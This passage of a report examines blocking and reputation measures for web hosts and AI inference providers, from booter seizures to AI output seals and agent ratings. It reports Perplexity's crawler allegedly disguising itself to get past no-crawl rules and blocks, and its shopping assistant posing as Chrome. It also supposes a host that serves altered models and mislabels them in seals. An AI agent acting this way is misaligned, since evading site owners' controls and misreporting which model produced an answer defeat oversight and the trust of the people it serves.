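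Volosovik, known to criminals as "yalishanda", kept a hosting service running for about five months after the American sanctions. The service used fast flux, which keeps switching a website's DNS entry between rented machines that hide the real server. In late April 2026 a customer complained on a criminal forum that the service had been down for days, and the forum banned Volosovik. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerges* (2026) gives a likely explanation, citing a court record that shows a Moscow court had placed Volosovik under house arrest in a payment fraud case.

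Intel 471, a security firm, had been tracking 2,240 of the service's customer domains, which ran through 179 addresses at 19 hosting companies. In June, 1,439 of the domains were still active, and about 80% of those still used known yalishanda infrastructure. The other 801 were inactive, but many of them may have been short-lived phishing sites that would have disappeared anyway. Of the domains that moved, the largest group, 84, went to Cloudflare, an American company that shields websites from attack. These customers ran a greater risk of detection by moving to a mainstream company in one of the countries that imposed the sanctions. Meanwhile, a former reseller of Volosovik's service had started a rival service that charged $80 per domain.

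On the day of the Media Land sanctions, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in the United States, Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published *Bulletproof Defense*, a guide to voluntary measures for internet providers and companies that defend their own networks. It recommends keeping a carefully checked list of malicious addresses and networks, reviewing it often because hosts move, and filtering the listed traffic at the edge of the network. It advises internet providers to tell customers about the filters and let them opt out. It also advises providers to verify new customers' identities, which would make it harder for a bulletproof host to rent replacement servers under a new name.

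### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms, a forum known for organised harassment, is a customer of hosting companies, but like a blocked host it had to replace suppliers that refused to serve it. Payment companies and hundreds of server-rental firms had dropped it over the years with little effect on its activity. In August 2022 a Canadian transgender activist whom forum members had been harassing began a campaign to make Cloudflare drop it as well. Cloudflare protected the forum from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a site with traffic until real visitors cannot get through.

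Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, collected all 10.1 million public posts on the forum up to the end of 2022, messages from its Telegram channels, and estimates of visits to its six main domains. They compared activity before and after Cloudflare withdrew on 3 September 2022, and checked whether members had moved to a rival forum.

Cloudflare's departure cut the forum's activity by about 20%, and the publicity brought in extra visitors for a day or two. The forum moved to DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, which dropped it two days later. A third protection company, DiamWall, served it until 15 September. The forum then went offline for a week. It returned on 27 September, but in late October several large transit providers refused to carry its traffic, which caused another week's outage. By the end of October it was stable again, using its owner's hosting company, home-made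 protection against attacks and routes through other networks.

By the end of the year, posts, active users and visits had all fallen by about half. Members had moved to Telegram during the outages, but most of that activity returned when the forum reopened. The rival forum showed no significant change.

The forum lost mainly casual users, 87% of whom left. The most active members had written 80% of the posts, and about half of these members stayed and posted almost as often as before. The forum also gained 1,488 newcomers, whose posts were markedly more toxic at first. Activity on the forum halved, but Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment outside it. The harm may have fallen by less than half if the most active members were responsible for most of the harassment.

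### DDoS-for-hire sites

Anyone with a few dollars can order a DDoS attack from a website known as a booter. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 it seized 13 more domains, used by 11 booters, nine of which had also had domains seized in December. Police in several countries also made arrests, and Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered.

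In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues counted visitors to the seized domains directly, because they ran the police notice displayed there. They estimated visits to other domains from commercial web statistics. They measured attacks using data from two networks of decoy servers, reports from a DDoS protection company, and the booters' own published counts.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
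|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks | Significant fall, for at most about six weeks | No significant fall |

Visits to the seized domains fell from 20,000–25,000 a day to about 2,500 within two weeks. Although three-quarters of the revived booters' new domains closely resembled the old ones, traffic to them stayed 80–90% below what the seized domains had received. The May seizures cut visits to these replacements by another 70%, but traffic recovered within two weeks. Hardly anyone visited the domains that the booters set up after this second wave of seizures.

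Attacks recovered much faster than visits. After the first wave, weekly attacks recorded by one network of decoys fell from about 45,000 to 25,000, and those recorded by the other fell from 80,000 to 40,000. Both had returned to normal by February. The dip may overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four sets of records showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures.

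The two largest booters survived both waves and, by their own figures, accounted for over half of all reported attacks. Small new services made up much of the rest. When a booter loses its domain, it loses its search ranking and its customers' bookmarks stop working, but those customers can go to a competitor. About a quarter of the IP addresses that visited a seized domain had visited at least one other.

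An earlier operation, the seizure of fifteen booter domains in December 2018, had a similar result. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that the seizure reduced traffic to the misconfigured servers that booters exploit, but made no significant difference to the attack traffic reaching victims.

The 2022 operation did drive some operators out of business. Twenty-three of the booters seized in the first wave never returned, and one operator tried to sell the source code. Forum users also talked more about the risk of arrest than they had five years earlier.

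### Blocking one piracy site or many

British courts have ordered internet providers to block piracy sites in stages, which lets researchers compare small and large blocks. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher and colleagues, 2020) uses individual browsing records to compare heavy users of the blocked sites with people who used them little or not at all, since a block should change heavy users' habits more.

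In 2012 the providers blocked one site, The Pirate Bay. Its users visited other piracy sites more, along with sites offering virtual private networks, which can get around such blocks, but they did not turn to legal services. When the providers blocked 53 sites at once in November 2014, piracy fell and affected users increased their use of legal subscription services by 7–12%. A block of 19 sites in 2013 had similar effects.

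The Pirate Bay's users could find another free site with a quick search. After the larger blocks, finding one took more effort, and legal services such as Netflix were easy to use. Many people who download films illegally will settle for a legal source, but spammers and extortionists have no legal substitute. The 2014 result is therefore a poor guide to how criminals would respond when their host disappears.

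### Why some hosts recover faster

How well a refusal works depends more on who is left to deal with the host than on how many companies refuse. McColo had two carriers, and when both withdrew, its customers took months to rebuild. MaxiDed's merchants could choose from hundreds of hosting companies, and only five of its fifteen biggest suppliers served both of the leading merchants. Even if all fifteen had refused, the merchants could have rented elsewhere, though perhaps at a higher price or in a worse location.

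A few suppliers are much harder to replace. The dark web version of Kiwi Farms, which can only be reached with special software, used a security certificate from Harica, a Greek organisation that was one of only two issuing them for such sites. In May 2023 Harica gave notice that it would revoke the certificate, but it postponed the decision a day later, partly because the forum had so few alternatives. Suppliers in this position have the most power and also do the most damage when they make mistakes.

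Pressure also has to last longer than the target's efforts to get around it. The campaign against Kiwi Farms produced nearly 900 tweets on its busiest day and almost none a few weeks later, while the forum's owner kept working to bring it back. When the National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning British users that DDoS attacks were illegal, attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks elsewhere continued to rise. The effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended. Court-ordered blocks, by contrast, stay in place when the public loses interest.

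A host can get out of reach of enforcement by moving to another country, but only if the service there is about as good. The share of seized booter domains registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second, so some operators seem to have moved their registrations abroad, which is easy to do. The FBI left one booter to foreign police because its domain and servers were both outside the United States.

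A host also can't count on a permissive country to stay permissive. DDoS-Guard, a Russian company beyond the reach of most of the campaigners, still dropped Kiwi Farms. Volosovik had worked from Russia for years, and a Moscow court put the host's owner under house arrest.

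## Does publishing a provider's reputation change its behaviour?

A bad reputation score changes a host's behaviour only if the host cares how it looks, or if customers read the score and go elsewhere. The score doesn't directly deprive the host of any service, whereas McColo lost its carriers and Kiwi Farms lost its protection against attacks.

### How to score a host

*Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) describes the usual way to calculate a provider's reputation. The publisher starts with a blocklist for some kind of abuse, such as phishing sites, which imitate banks and other companies to steal passwords. It then identifies each site's hosting provider, counts the sites per provider and divides each count by an estimate of the provider's size. Each combination of blocklist and size estimate gives a separate score.

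Suppose a large provider, Bigbarn, hosts 400,000 domains and a small one, Smallholt, hosts 5,000. Over three months, a blocklist records 600 phishing sites at Bigbarn and 40 at Smallholt. Bigbarn has fifteen times as many phishing sites, but Smallholt has more than five times as many per domain hosted.

Bigbarn also sells home broadband, so it uses only 100,000 of its million internet addresses for hosting. Smallholt uses all 10,000 of its addresses for hosting.

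| | Bigbarn | Smallholt |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites found | 600 | 40 |
| Per 1,000 domains | 1.5 | 8 |
| Per 1,000 addresses of any kind | 0.6 | 4 |
| Per 1,000 addresses used for hosting | 6 | 4 |

Publishers most often divide abuse counts by all of a provider's addresses, because that number is the easiest to get, but this makes large companies like Bigbarn look better than they should. If publishers count only hosting addresses, Bigbarn looks worse than Smallholt, mainly because it puts about four websites on each address while Smallholt's customers rent whole servers. Counting domains avoids that problem but underestimates the size of free hosting services, where thousands of customers may share one domain. Very small hosts are hard to score by any of these methods. For example, two customers with one phishing site each would give a host with 200 domains a rate of 10 per 1,000, which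 is worse than Smallholt's.

Dividing by size doesn't correct for abuse that the blocklist missed. If most reports come from American banks, the list will catch more of the phishing aimed at Americans. Suppose it caught 60% of the phishing sites at Bigbarn and only 20% of those at Smallholt. The true rates would be 2.5 and 40 per 1,000 domains. A publisher can't know those percentages, but it can repeat the calculation with other blocklists and see whether the ranking changes. Even if the lists agree, they may all have missed the same abuse, as they probably did with much of the abuse by MaxiDed's customers.

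Another kind of score measures how long abuse stays online, and it needs no adjustment for the provider's size. Heron, the hypothetical inference provider that closes offending accounts within a day of a complaint, would score well.

Scores can also help a government decide which hosts to look at first. *Security Reputation Metrics* (2023) describes a study meant to identify the worst hosting providers under Dutch jurisdiction.

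### The spam-ranking experiment

*How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomised experiment that tested the effect of publicity on 7,919 American organisations. The researchers divided the organisations into groups of three, matched by industry and size, according to Brooks's *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*. One organisation in each group heard nothing. Another received a private email with its spam volume, its rank among similar organisations and some of the internet addresses responsible. The third received a similar report and learned that anyone could look up its figures on a public website.

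Over the next six months, the private reports had no effect. Among the organisations whose figures were published, the worst quarter of spammers cut their spam by a third, while the smaller spammers probably didn't cut theirs. Each arm had about 2,640 organisations, so the main result comes from roughly 660 of them. Every organisation in the public arm also got an email, so the experiment can't show whether a ranking would affect an organisation that didn't know about it.

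The strongest responses came from technology companies and from service organisations such as banks, hospitals and universities. Most spam comes from infected computers, so a bank that sends a lot of it may also be failing to protect its customers' data, which gives those customers a reason to care about the ranking. These organisations were probably not making money from the spam.

*Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness* (Zhuang, Choi and colleagues) reports a similar experiment on 1,262 Asian firms that covered phishing sites as well as spam. Among firms that were not web hosts, spam fell but the effect on phishing was marginal. *Information Disclosure and Security Policy Design* (Choi, Zhuang and colleagues), a poster on the same experiment, suggests that phishing sites hosted by malicious parties may need stronger regulation. A bulletproof host has little reason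 to fear a published ranking, because showing criminals how much abuse it tolerates could bring it customers.

A recent French study also found that private reports made no difference. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) checked 129 maritime organisations for security weaknesses visible from outside. In March 2026 the researchers emailed reports covering 40 of them, with advice on what to fix, and used the other 89 for comparison. Eight months later, about half of the serious weaknesses had gone, at the same rate in both groups.

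The notices about vulnerable NTP servers seem to have worked much better, perhaps because some recipients knew the senders and the attacks were costing them money.

### Why publicity did little about forged addresses

The NTP attacks worked because attackers could forge the victim's address on their requests. The network hosting the attacker's machine can prevent this through source address validation, which discards outgoing packets whose source address belongs to somebody else. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) points out that the operator pays for this check while the rest of the internet benefits.

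Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019), in *Network hygiene, incentives, and regulation*, measured which networks let forged packets out and tried many ways of getting operators to stop them. Operators fixed 352 blocks of 256 addresses, about one in eleven of those that let forged packets out. The rest remained open, 21% of them for more than six months. Some of the 352 might have been fixed anyway, and the total doesn't show how much private notices or public naming contributed.

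The victim of such an attack receives traffic from NTP servers, and the servers receive requests that seem to come from the victim. Neither the victim nor the servers' operators can easily tell which network let the forged packets out, so nobody refuses that network's traffic. In the earlier inequality, *r* × *V* > *C* + *A*, this makes *r* zero. The network's operator earns nothing from the forgery, so *A* is about zero. *C* is positive, because somebody has to configure the check and a mistake could block paying customers. The operator therefore loses money by complying, even if the check is cheap.

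Publicity could change this if customers left an operator over its bad record, but they have little reason to leave because the forged packets harm strangers. *SPOOFER*, a flyer from CAIDA, the research group that runs the measurements, lists naming and shaming among the possible incentives, along with regulation, liability, insurance and safer defaults from equipment makers. Regulation and liability could make the operator bear some of the cost of the attacks even if its customers didn't care.

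A safety ranking of AI hosts would probably have the same weakness. If one of Heron's customers uses an altered model to defraud a stranger, the other customers lose nothing. Some of them may have chosen Heron because it offers models that rarely refuse, and a bad safety score would help more people like them find it. The score might matter more to a bank or hospital that worried about others knowing it used Heron.

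### Moonshot's test of Kimi providers

Customers care whether an inference provider runs a model properly. Two providers using the same weights may not give equally good answers, because providers compress weights to save money, limit the length of answers, or introduce bugs.

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, received many complaints about how Kimi K2 handled tool calls. Tool calls, which agents rely on, are structured requests from a model for another program to act, for instance by searching the web or running code. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 test requests to each provider and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

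The main measure is whether the provider's copy of the model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. *Precision* is the share of the provider's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and *recall* is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the provider also made. The similarity score combines them:

similarity = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so even Moonshot's own service doesn't score 100% when tested again. On the September 2025 version of K2, its lowest score was 82.71%, and Moonshot accepted anything above 80% from other providers. A second measure gives the share of tool calls that were correctly formatted. These are some of the results for that version, from 15 November 2025:

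| Provider | Tool calls | Similarity | Correctly formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | (reference) | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 80% or more | 100% |
| Together | 1,266 | 80% or more | 72% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Nebius called tools about half as often as Moonshot. Chutes, running another model, K2 Thinking, called them too often, making 3,657 calls where Moonshot made 1,958. Its similarity score of 68.1% implies it made nearly all the calls Moonshot did, plus more than 1,700 others.

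Many of the formatting errors probably came from software that the providers shared. Baseten, Together, AtlasCloud and Volc all scored between 71% and 73% on formatting. In Moonshot's tests, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, scored 76% and 73%. An engineer had already used Moonshot's test to track down tool-calling faults in vLLM, as vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes. Part of the fix was to use newer versions of template files that came with the model, so the providers were not entirely to blame.

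### Did the providers improve?

Moonshot's results don't show whether the listed providers improved. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI* summarises an earlier round and puts Chutes and AtlasCloud near 49%, but apparently on a different measure.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b provides a better before-and-after comparison. Within days of the model's release in August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis published one benchmark's scores for the providers that served it. Several reached 93.3%, while Microsoft's Azure scored 80% and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, scored 36.7%. Groq and Azure later improved, according to the programmer Simon Willison. By September, most providers had similar scores.

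Publicity may not explain all of this. Clark (2025), who works at OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many inference providers, reports in *Provider Variance* that providers' performance on several models improved as they got used to running them. Nobody has compared providers that appeared in a public ranking with similar ones that didn't.

In 2026 Moonshot AI replaced its test with a broader one that also checks image handling, long answers and programming. The announcement, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, promises a public leaderboard but gives results only for Moonshot's own service. Moonshot also now gives providers early access to models so they can fix problems before customers notice.

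In August 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a regular ranking called the Endpoint Accuracy Index. It runs each model on its own machines, gives every provider the same tests of tool use, reasoning and long documents, and reports each provider's score as a percentage of the score from those machines. At launch, it found large differences between providers, and some providers of GLM-5.2 cut answers off so early that they got half the reference score or less on the reasoning test (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By November, the eleven services offering Kimi K3, including Moonshot's own, all scored between 95% and 101% (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, 2026). Because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are different models, the narrow range doesn't prove that the ranking made providers more careful.

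OpenRouter does more than publish scores. In October 2025 it planned to test providers soon after each new model came out and show them the results privately. It would stop using any whose results fell outside an acceptable range until they fixed the problem. Since March 2026 it has automatically moved poor performers to the back of the queue for requests that involve tools, reassessing them about every five minutes.

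*Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that in the first two days, tool-call errors fell from about 8% to about 1% for two GLM models and from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b. Those figures measure what OpenRouter's customers received, so they could have improved because OpenRouter sent requests elsewhere, even if no provider fixed anything. But OpenRouter says that providers tend to fix problems quickly when it points them out. Its private reports may work better than those in the spam experiment because a provider that ignores them can lose business.

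### Who would pay for a safety rating?

Moonshot's test, the Endpoint Accuracy Index and OpenRouter's rankings measure quality, not safety. A provider could get a perfect score while serving anyone who paid and ignoring every abuse complaint. A provider that added a safety filter could lose points if the filter blocked some of the test requests.

The organisations that produce these ratings have commercial reasons to do so. Moonshot sells access to the same models as the providers it tests, and poor service from those providers hurts Kimi's reputation. OpenRouter wants its customers' requests to succeed. Artificial Analysis is a private company whose investors include the AI researcher Andrew Ng, according to a disclosure in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

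A safety rating would mostly benefit people who never buy anything from an AI host, so it would be harder to fund this way. The spam experiment had a grant from the US National Science Foundation. Andrew Whinston, one of its researchers, wanted the federal government to set up an outside body to monitor companies' security and publicly report the worst offenders.

The tests need not take much time or hardware. Moonshot's newer test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. A safety rater could send hosts a fixed set of dangerous requests and count how many each fulfilled. It could also open test accounts, report them for abuse, and time how long each host took to close them. Heron would do well on the second test, but its two altered models would probably fail the first.

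## Can anyone tell which host is behind an output or an agent?

A rater who sends test requests to an inference provider knows which company is answering. But victims of misuse usually can't tell which host was involved, because an AI host seldom connects to them directly, the way an open relay connects to a mail server.

### What the victim sees

Suppose one of Heron's customers asks an altered model for 200 versions of a fake invoice and emails them from an ordinary mail account. The messages reach the recipients' servers from the mail company's address. The mail company may close the account after complaints, and a DNSBL may list its server, but nothing in the messages identifies Heron. Even a paying customer must rely on the provider's word about which model wrote an answer, as Flores notes in the draft proposing AIRP, a signing system for AI outputs.

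A host could watermark its models' text by making them favour certain words in a pattern that software can detect. Heron has little reason to do so, and a customer who wanted to hide the text's origin could have another model reword it.

Agents contact other people's machines, but often from a different machine than the one running the model. An agent consists of a model that chooses each action and a program that carries it out, which can run in different places. The operator may run the program on a rented server, send its traffic through a proxy, or use a cloud browser service, which runs browsers for many customers. The target then sees the address of the server, proxy or browser service. If the program runs in the user's own browser, the target sees a home internet connection and what looks like a person using Chrome. The program gets its next instruction from Heron over a separate connection,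 which the target can't observe.

Someone who runs downloaded weights at home doesn't contact any host. Hugging Face may have a record of the original download, but that record could be years old, and the user may have copied the file from someone else.

Police can sometimes trace the mail account to a person and that person's card payments to Heron, but a blocklist publisher can't demand those records. It could list hosts much more easily for what they offer than for the harm they cause, since it can find Heron's altered models by opening an account. An abuse rate like the ones for web hosts would be much harder to calculate, because nobody could count the frauds that began at each provider.

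### How AIRP would work

AIRP, the Accountable Inference Reputation Protocol, borrows from three standards for authenticating email. DKIM lets a domain sign its messages, SPF lets it publish which servers may send mail in its name, and DMARC lets it tell recipients what to do when those checks fail. AIRP's counterparts are, in order, a signed seal on each answer, a register of the web addresses where each provider serves its models, and a declared policy on whether the provider seals every answer.

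Suppose Heron adopts AIRP, and a software company called Marlow buys Heron's answers through a routing service. Heron creates a private key for signing and a public key that others use to check its signatures. An organisation called a registrar then adds Heron to the Serving Register, a file the registrar signs. Heron's entry lists its authorised web addresses, the models it serves, its public keys, and its status, which is active, probationary or revoked.

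Heron also adds a DNS record to its own domain. The record names Heron's entry, gives the register's location and contains a fingerprint of Heron's public keys. Someone who stole the registrar's signing key could write a false entry for Heron, but the keys in it wouldn't match the fingerprint.

When Marlow sends a request, its software attaches a random identifier. Heron signs its answer along with the identifier, the time, its own name, the model's name and a fingerprint of the request it received. The signature covers the exact bytes of the answer, so changing even a comma would invalidate it. The identifier prevents anyone from passing off an old answer as a reply to a new question, and the fingerprint shows whether the routing service changed the question on the way. If Heron sends the answer a few words at a time, as chat services do, it attaches one signature before the first word and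 another after the last. The first signature lets Marlow reject a wrong provider or an unregistered model before its users see anything.

Marlow's software must look up the provider it meant to use rather than the one the seal names, because an impostor's seal would match the impostor's own entry. It gets the register and checks that the registrar signed it, that Heron's entry is still valid, and that the keys in that entry match the DNS fingerprint. It then checks the seal's signature, the names of the provider and model, and whether Heron signed within the last five minutes.

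If a valid seal arrives from an address that Heron never registered, the software accepts the answer but reports that someone relayed it. Honest routing services can therefore pass answers on. A service that charged Marlow for an expensive model but used a cheap one would have to either deliver a seal naming the cheap one or remove the seal.

The declared policy deals with removed seals. If Heron's policy is "all", any unsealed answer in its name fails the check. If the policy is "none", a missing seal doesn't indicate whether the answer came from Heron. The policy appears in both the register and the DNS record, and if the two differ, the stricter version applies.

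The register could also serve as a blocklist. If the registrar marked Heron as revoked, every program that checked seals would stop accepting answers as Heron's the next time it fetched the register. Flores recommends that each downloaded copy of the register expire after an hour. But the draft does not specify who would run the register, what would justify revoking a provider, or what a customer should do with an answer that fails the check.

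### What a seal doesn't prove

According to Flores, a valid seal proves only that someone with Heron's private key claimed that a certain model produced the sealed bytes at about that time. It doesn't prove that the claim is true, or that the answer is accurate or safe. Heron could run one of its altered models and name the original in the seal.

If Marlow found out some other way, the seal would be lasting evidence of the lie. Heron could weaken that evidence by declaring its key stolen, which would invalidate every seal made with that key. An outsider couldn't tell whether the key had really been stolen. The draft's two sample formats for answers that arrive in pieces also leave out tool calls, so they wouldn't cover the instructions a model gives an agent.

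A bigger problem for tracing misuse is that the seal goes to the customer. The fraudster receives sealed answers from Heron and copies the fake invoices into emails without the seals. DKIM lets the recipient of a suspicious email check its signature, but the victims of this fraud would have nothing to check. AIRP would help them only if police later found the sealed answers on the fraudster's computer.

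### Who is behind AIRP?

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF. Flores submitted AIRP on his own, and the draft expires on 8 February 2027. It replaced *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), his individual submission of 3 August 2026. Flores has written software that checks seals and has tried it with a simulated provider, but in August he knew of no real inference provider that signed its answers. *The Crovia Seal* (En Nakhai, 2026), an individual draft from May, proposed cryptographic receipts for AI outputs and was due to expire on 6 November.

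Flores runs Himalogic and develops education technology. In CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*, he discloses "a direct interest in the kind of infrastructure described". He has also applied for a provisional US patent on software that holds back and monitors answers after they reach the customer. His *Statement about IPR related to draft-flores-aidp-provenance* (Flores, 2026) promises not to claim the seal or the register, so other companies could use both without paying him.

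Flores argues that governments could get AIRP adopted by requiring it from companies that sell AI to them or offer AI to children. Large mail providers did something similar when they required authentication from anyone sending mail to their users. A purchasing rule might well lead mainstream providers to adopt AIRP, but Heron could ignore the rule unless it wanted government customers.

### Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity

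Websites have long relied on bots to identify themselves. A web request can carry a line of text called a user agent, which names the browser or bot that sent it, but a bot can easily give the name of an ordinary browser. A site owner can also ask bots to stay away by publishing a file called robots.txt, but bots can ignore it.

Cloudflare keeps a list of verified bots that identify themselves, so that the websites it protects can let them through. Until August 2025 the list included Perplexity, an AI company whose service answers questions by reading web pages.

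In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues at Cloudflare explained why the company had removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity's crawler first visited a site under its own name. If the site blocked it, more requests arrived with a different user agent and from other networks. To test this, the team set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, told all bots to keep out, and asked Perplexity about them. Its answers described what was on the pages. Cloudflare also added rules to block the disguised crawler.

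Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for someone else's traffic. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports its claim that three to six million of the daily requests came from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that Perplexity used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If so, Perplexity was responsible for at most 1.5% of that traffic. It also said that its assistant fetched pages because a user had just asked about them, which it considered different from crawling the web to collect data. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* quotes Perplexity's complaint that Cloudflare's systems were "fundamentally inadequate" for telling assistants from threats.

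Perplexity's objection about BrowserBase concerns the amount of traffic. It doesn't explain why somebody fetched pages from the test websites after Cloudflare asked Perplexity about them, even though robots.txt disallowed all bots. Perplexity had a reasonable argument that robots.txt shouldn't apply to a page a user has asked for, but that is a separate question. If an experienced network company could confuse one cloud browser customer with another, a volunteer running a blocklist would probably make the same mistake more often.

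Removing Perplexity from the list affected only the requests it sent under its own name. To stop the disguised requests, Cloudflare first had to recognise them by other means.

### Signed requests and agent identifiers

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, which would show anyone dealing with an AI agent that it was one, and possibly which one. A companion proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), would give an identifier to each running instance, such as a single chat session. Someone dealing with the agent could use the identifier to look up its safety certifications or find whom to contact if it malfunctioned, and an investigator could use it as a starting point after an incident.

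An identifier in plain text would be as easy to fake as a user agent. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signing web requests, addresses this. An agent's operator publishes a public key on its own domain. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the public key's address. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature, which identifies the operator whatever network the request came from, unless someone has stolen the private key.

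Unlike an AIRP seal, this signature reaches the website the agent visits. But it identifies the agent's operator, who may not host the model. If a small company built a shopping agent on one of Heron's models, the agent's requests would carry the small company's signature. A website trying to refuse agents that run on Heron's models would also need the operator to disclose its supplier, and would have to trust the answer.

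OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was already signing its requests with Web Bot Auth in August 2025, according to Corral and colleagues. One agent from a large developer is weak evidence of wider adoption, then or now. Operators who mean harm can leave their requests unsigned. Agents on the open internet have no central governing authority (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*), so nobody can make every operator sign.

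### Amazon's suit over Comet

Perplexity also makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when the assistant was shopping, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, then turned it back on and disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser.

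A federal judge ordered Perplexity in March 2026 to keep its AI shopping assistant out of Amazon accounts. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and threw it out on 4 August.

The ruling depended on which machine contacts Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers.

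The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, applies to whoever accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that the user accesses Amazon and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". A similar claim under Californian law failed for the same reason.

The judges kept the decision narrow, saying they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds and noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a company that does more to help its users' agents could cross an undefined line and become legally responsible for the access.

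Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The suit has gone back to the lower court. There appears to be no later ruling as of early December, so Amazon currently has no court order against the assistant.

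Amazon could identify Perplexity because Perplexity advertises Comet openly, but a host like Heron would be harder to identify. A user could connect a browser agent to Heron one day and to another provider the next, and Amazon would see the same browser and the same account. If Amazon closed the account, it would lose a customer with almost no effect on Heron.

### Ratings for agents that anyone can register

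ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers that no single company controls. It gives each agent an identity and lets others rate it, so agents from different companies can decide whether to deal with one another. It has been running since January 2026.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every agent registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3% of the registered identities on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file with at least one address for reaching the agent.

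An agent's registered owner and operators can't rate it, but anyone else can, without showing they have used it. An owner can get around the ban by sending a little money to a new account and rating the agent from there. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

The standard's built-in score is a plain average, and individual ratings have practically no upper or lower limit. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, someone can move the average to any target *t* with a single rating of

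(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

If an agent has ten ratings that average 80, a single rating of 190 (11 × 90 − 10 × 80) raises the average to 90. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

Capping ratings at 100 would be of limited help. The agent with ten ratings would then need ten perfect scores to reach 90, but most agents have so few ratings that one perfect score is typically enough.

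To find fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same original source, then recalculated the scores without them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as suspect | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
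| Rated agents left without any feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Across the three blockchains, about 82% of the rated agents had no feedback remaining. Some of the flagged reviewers may be honest, because one company could legitimately fund many customers' accounts. But the largest groups also gave the same few scores and labels to long series of agents, which looks automated.

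### New names and allowlists

An allowlist names the parties that may come in, and everyone else stays out. A blocklist lets strangers in until someone lists them, so a blocked party can return under a new name and carry on until the publisher notices. That pays whenever

*g* × *d* > *c*

where *g* is the daily profit from abuse, *d* is the number of days before the publisher lists the new name, and *c* is the cost of getting one.

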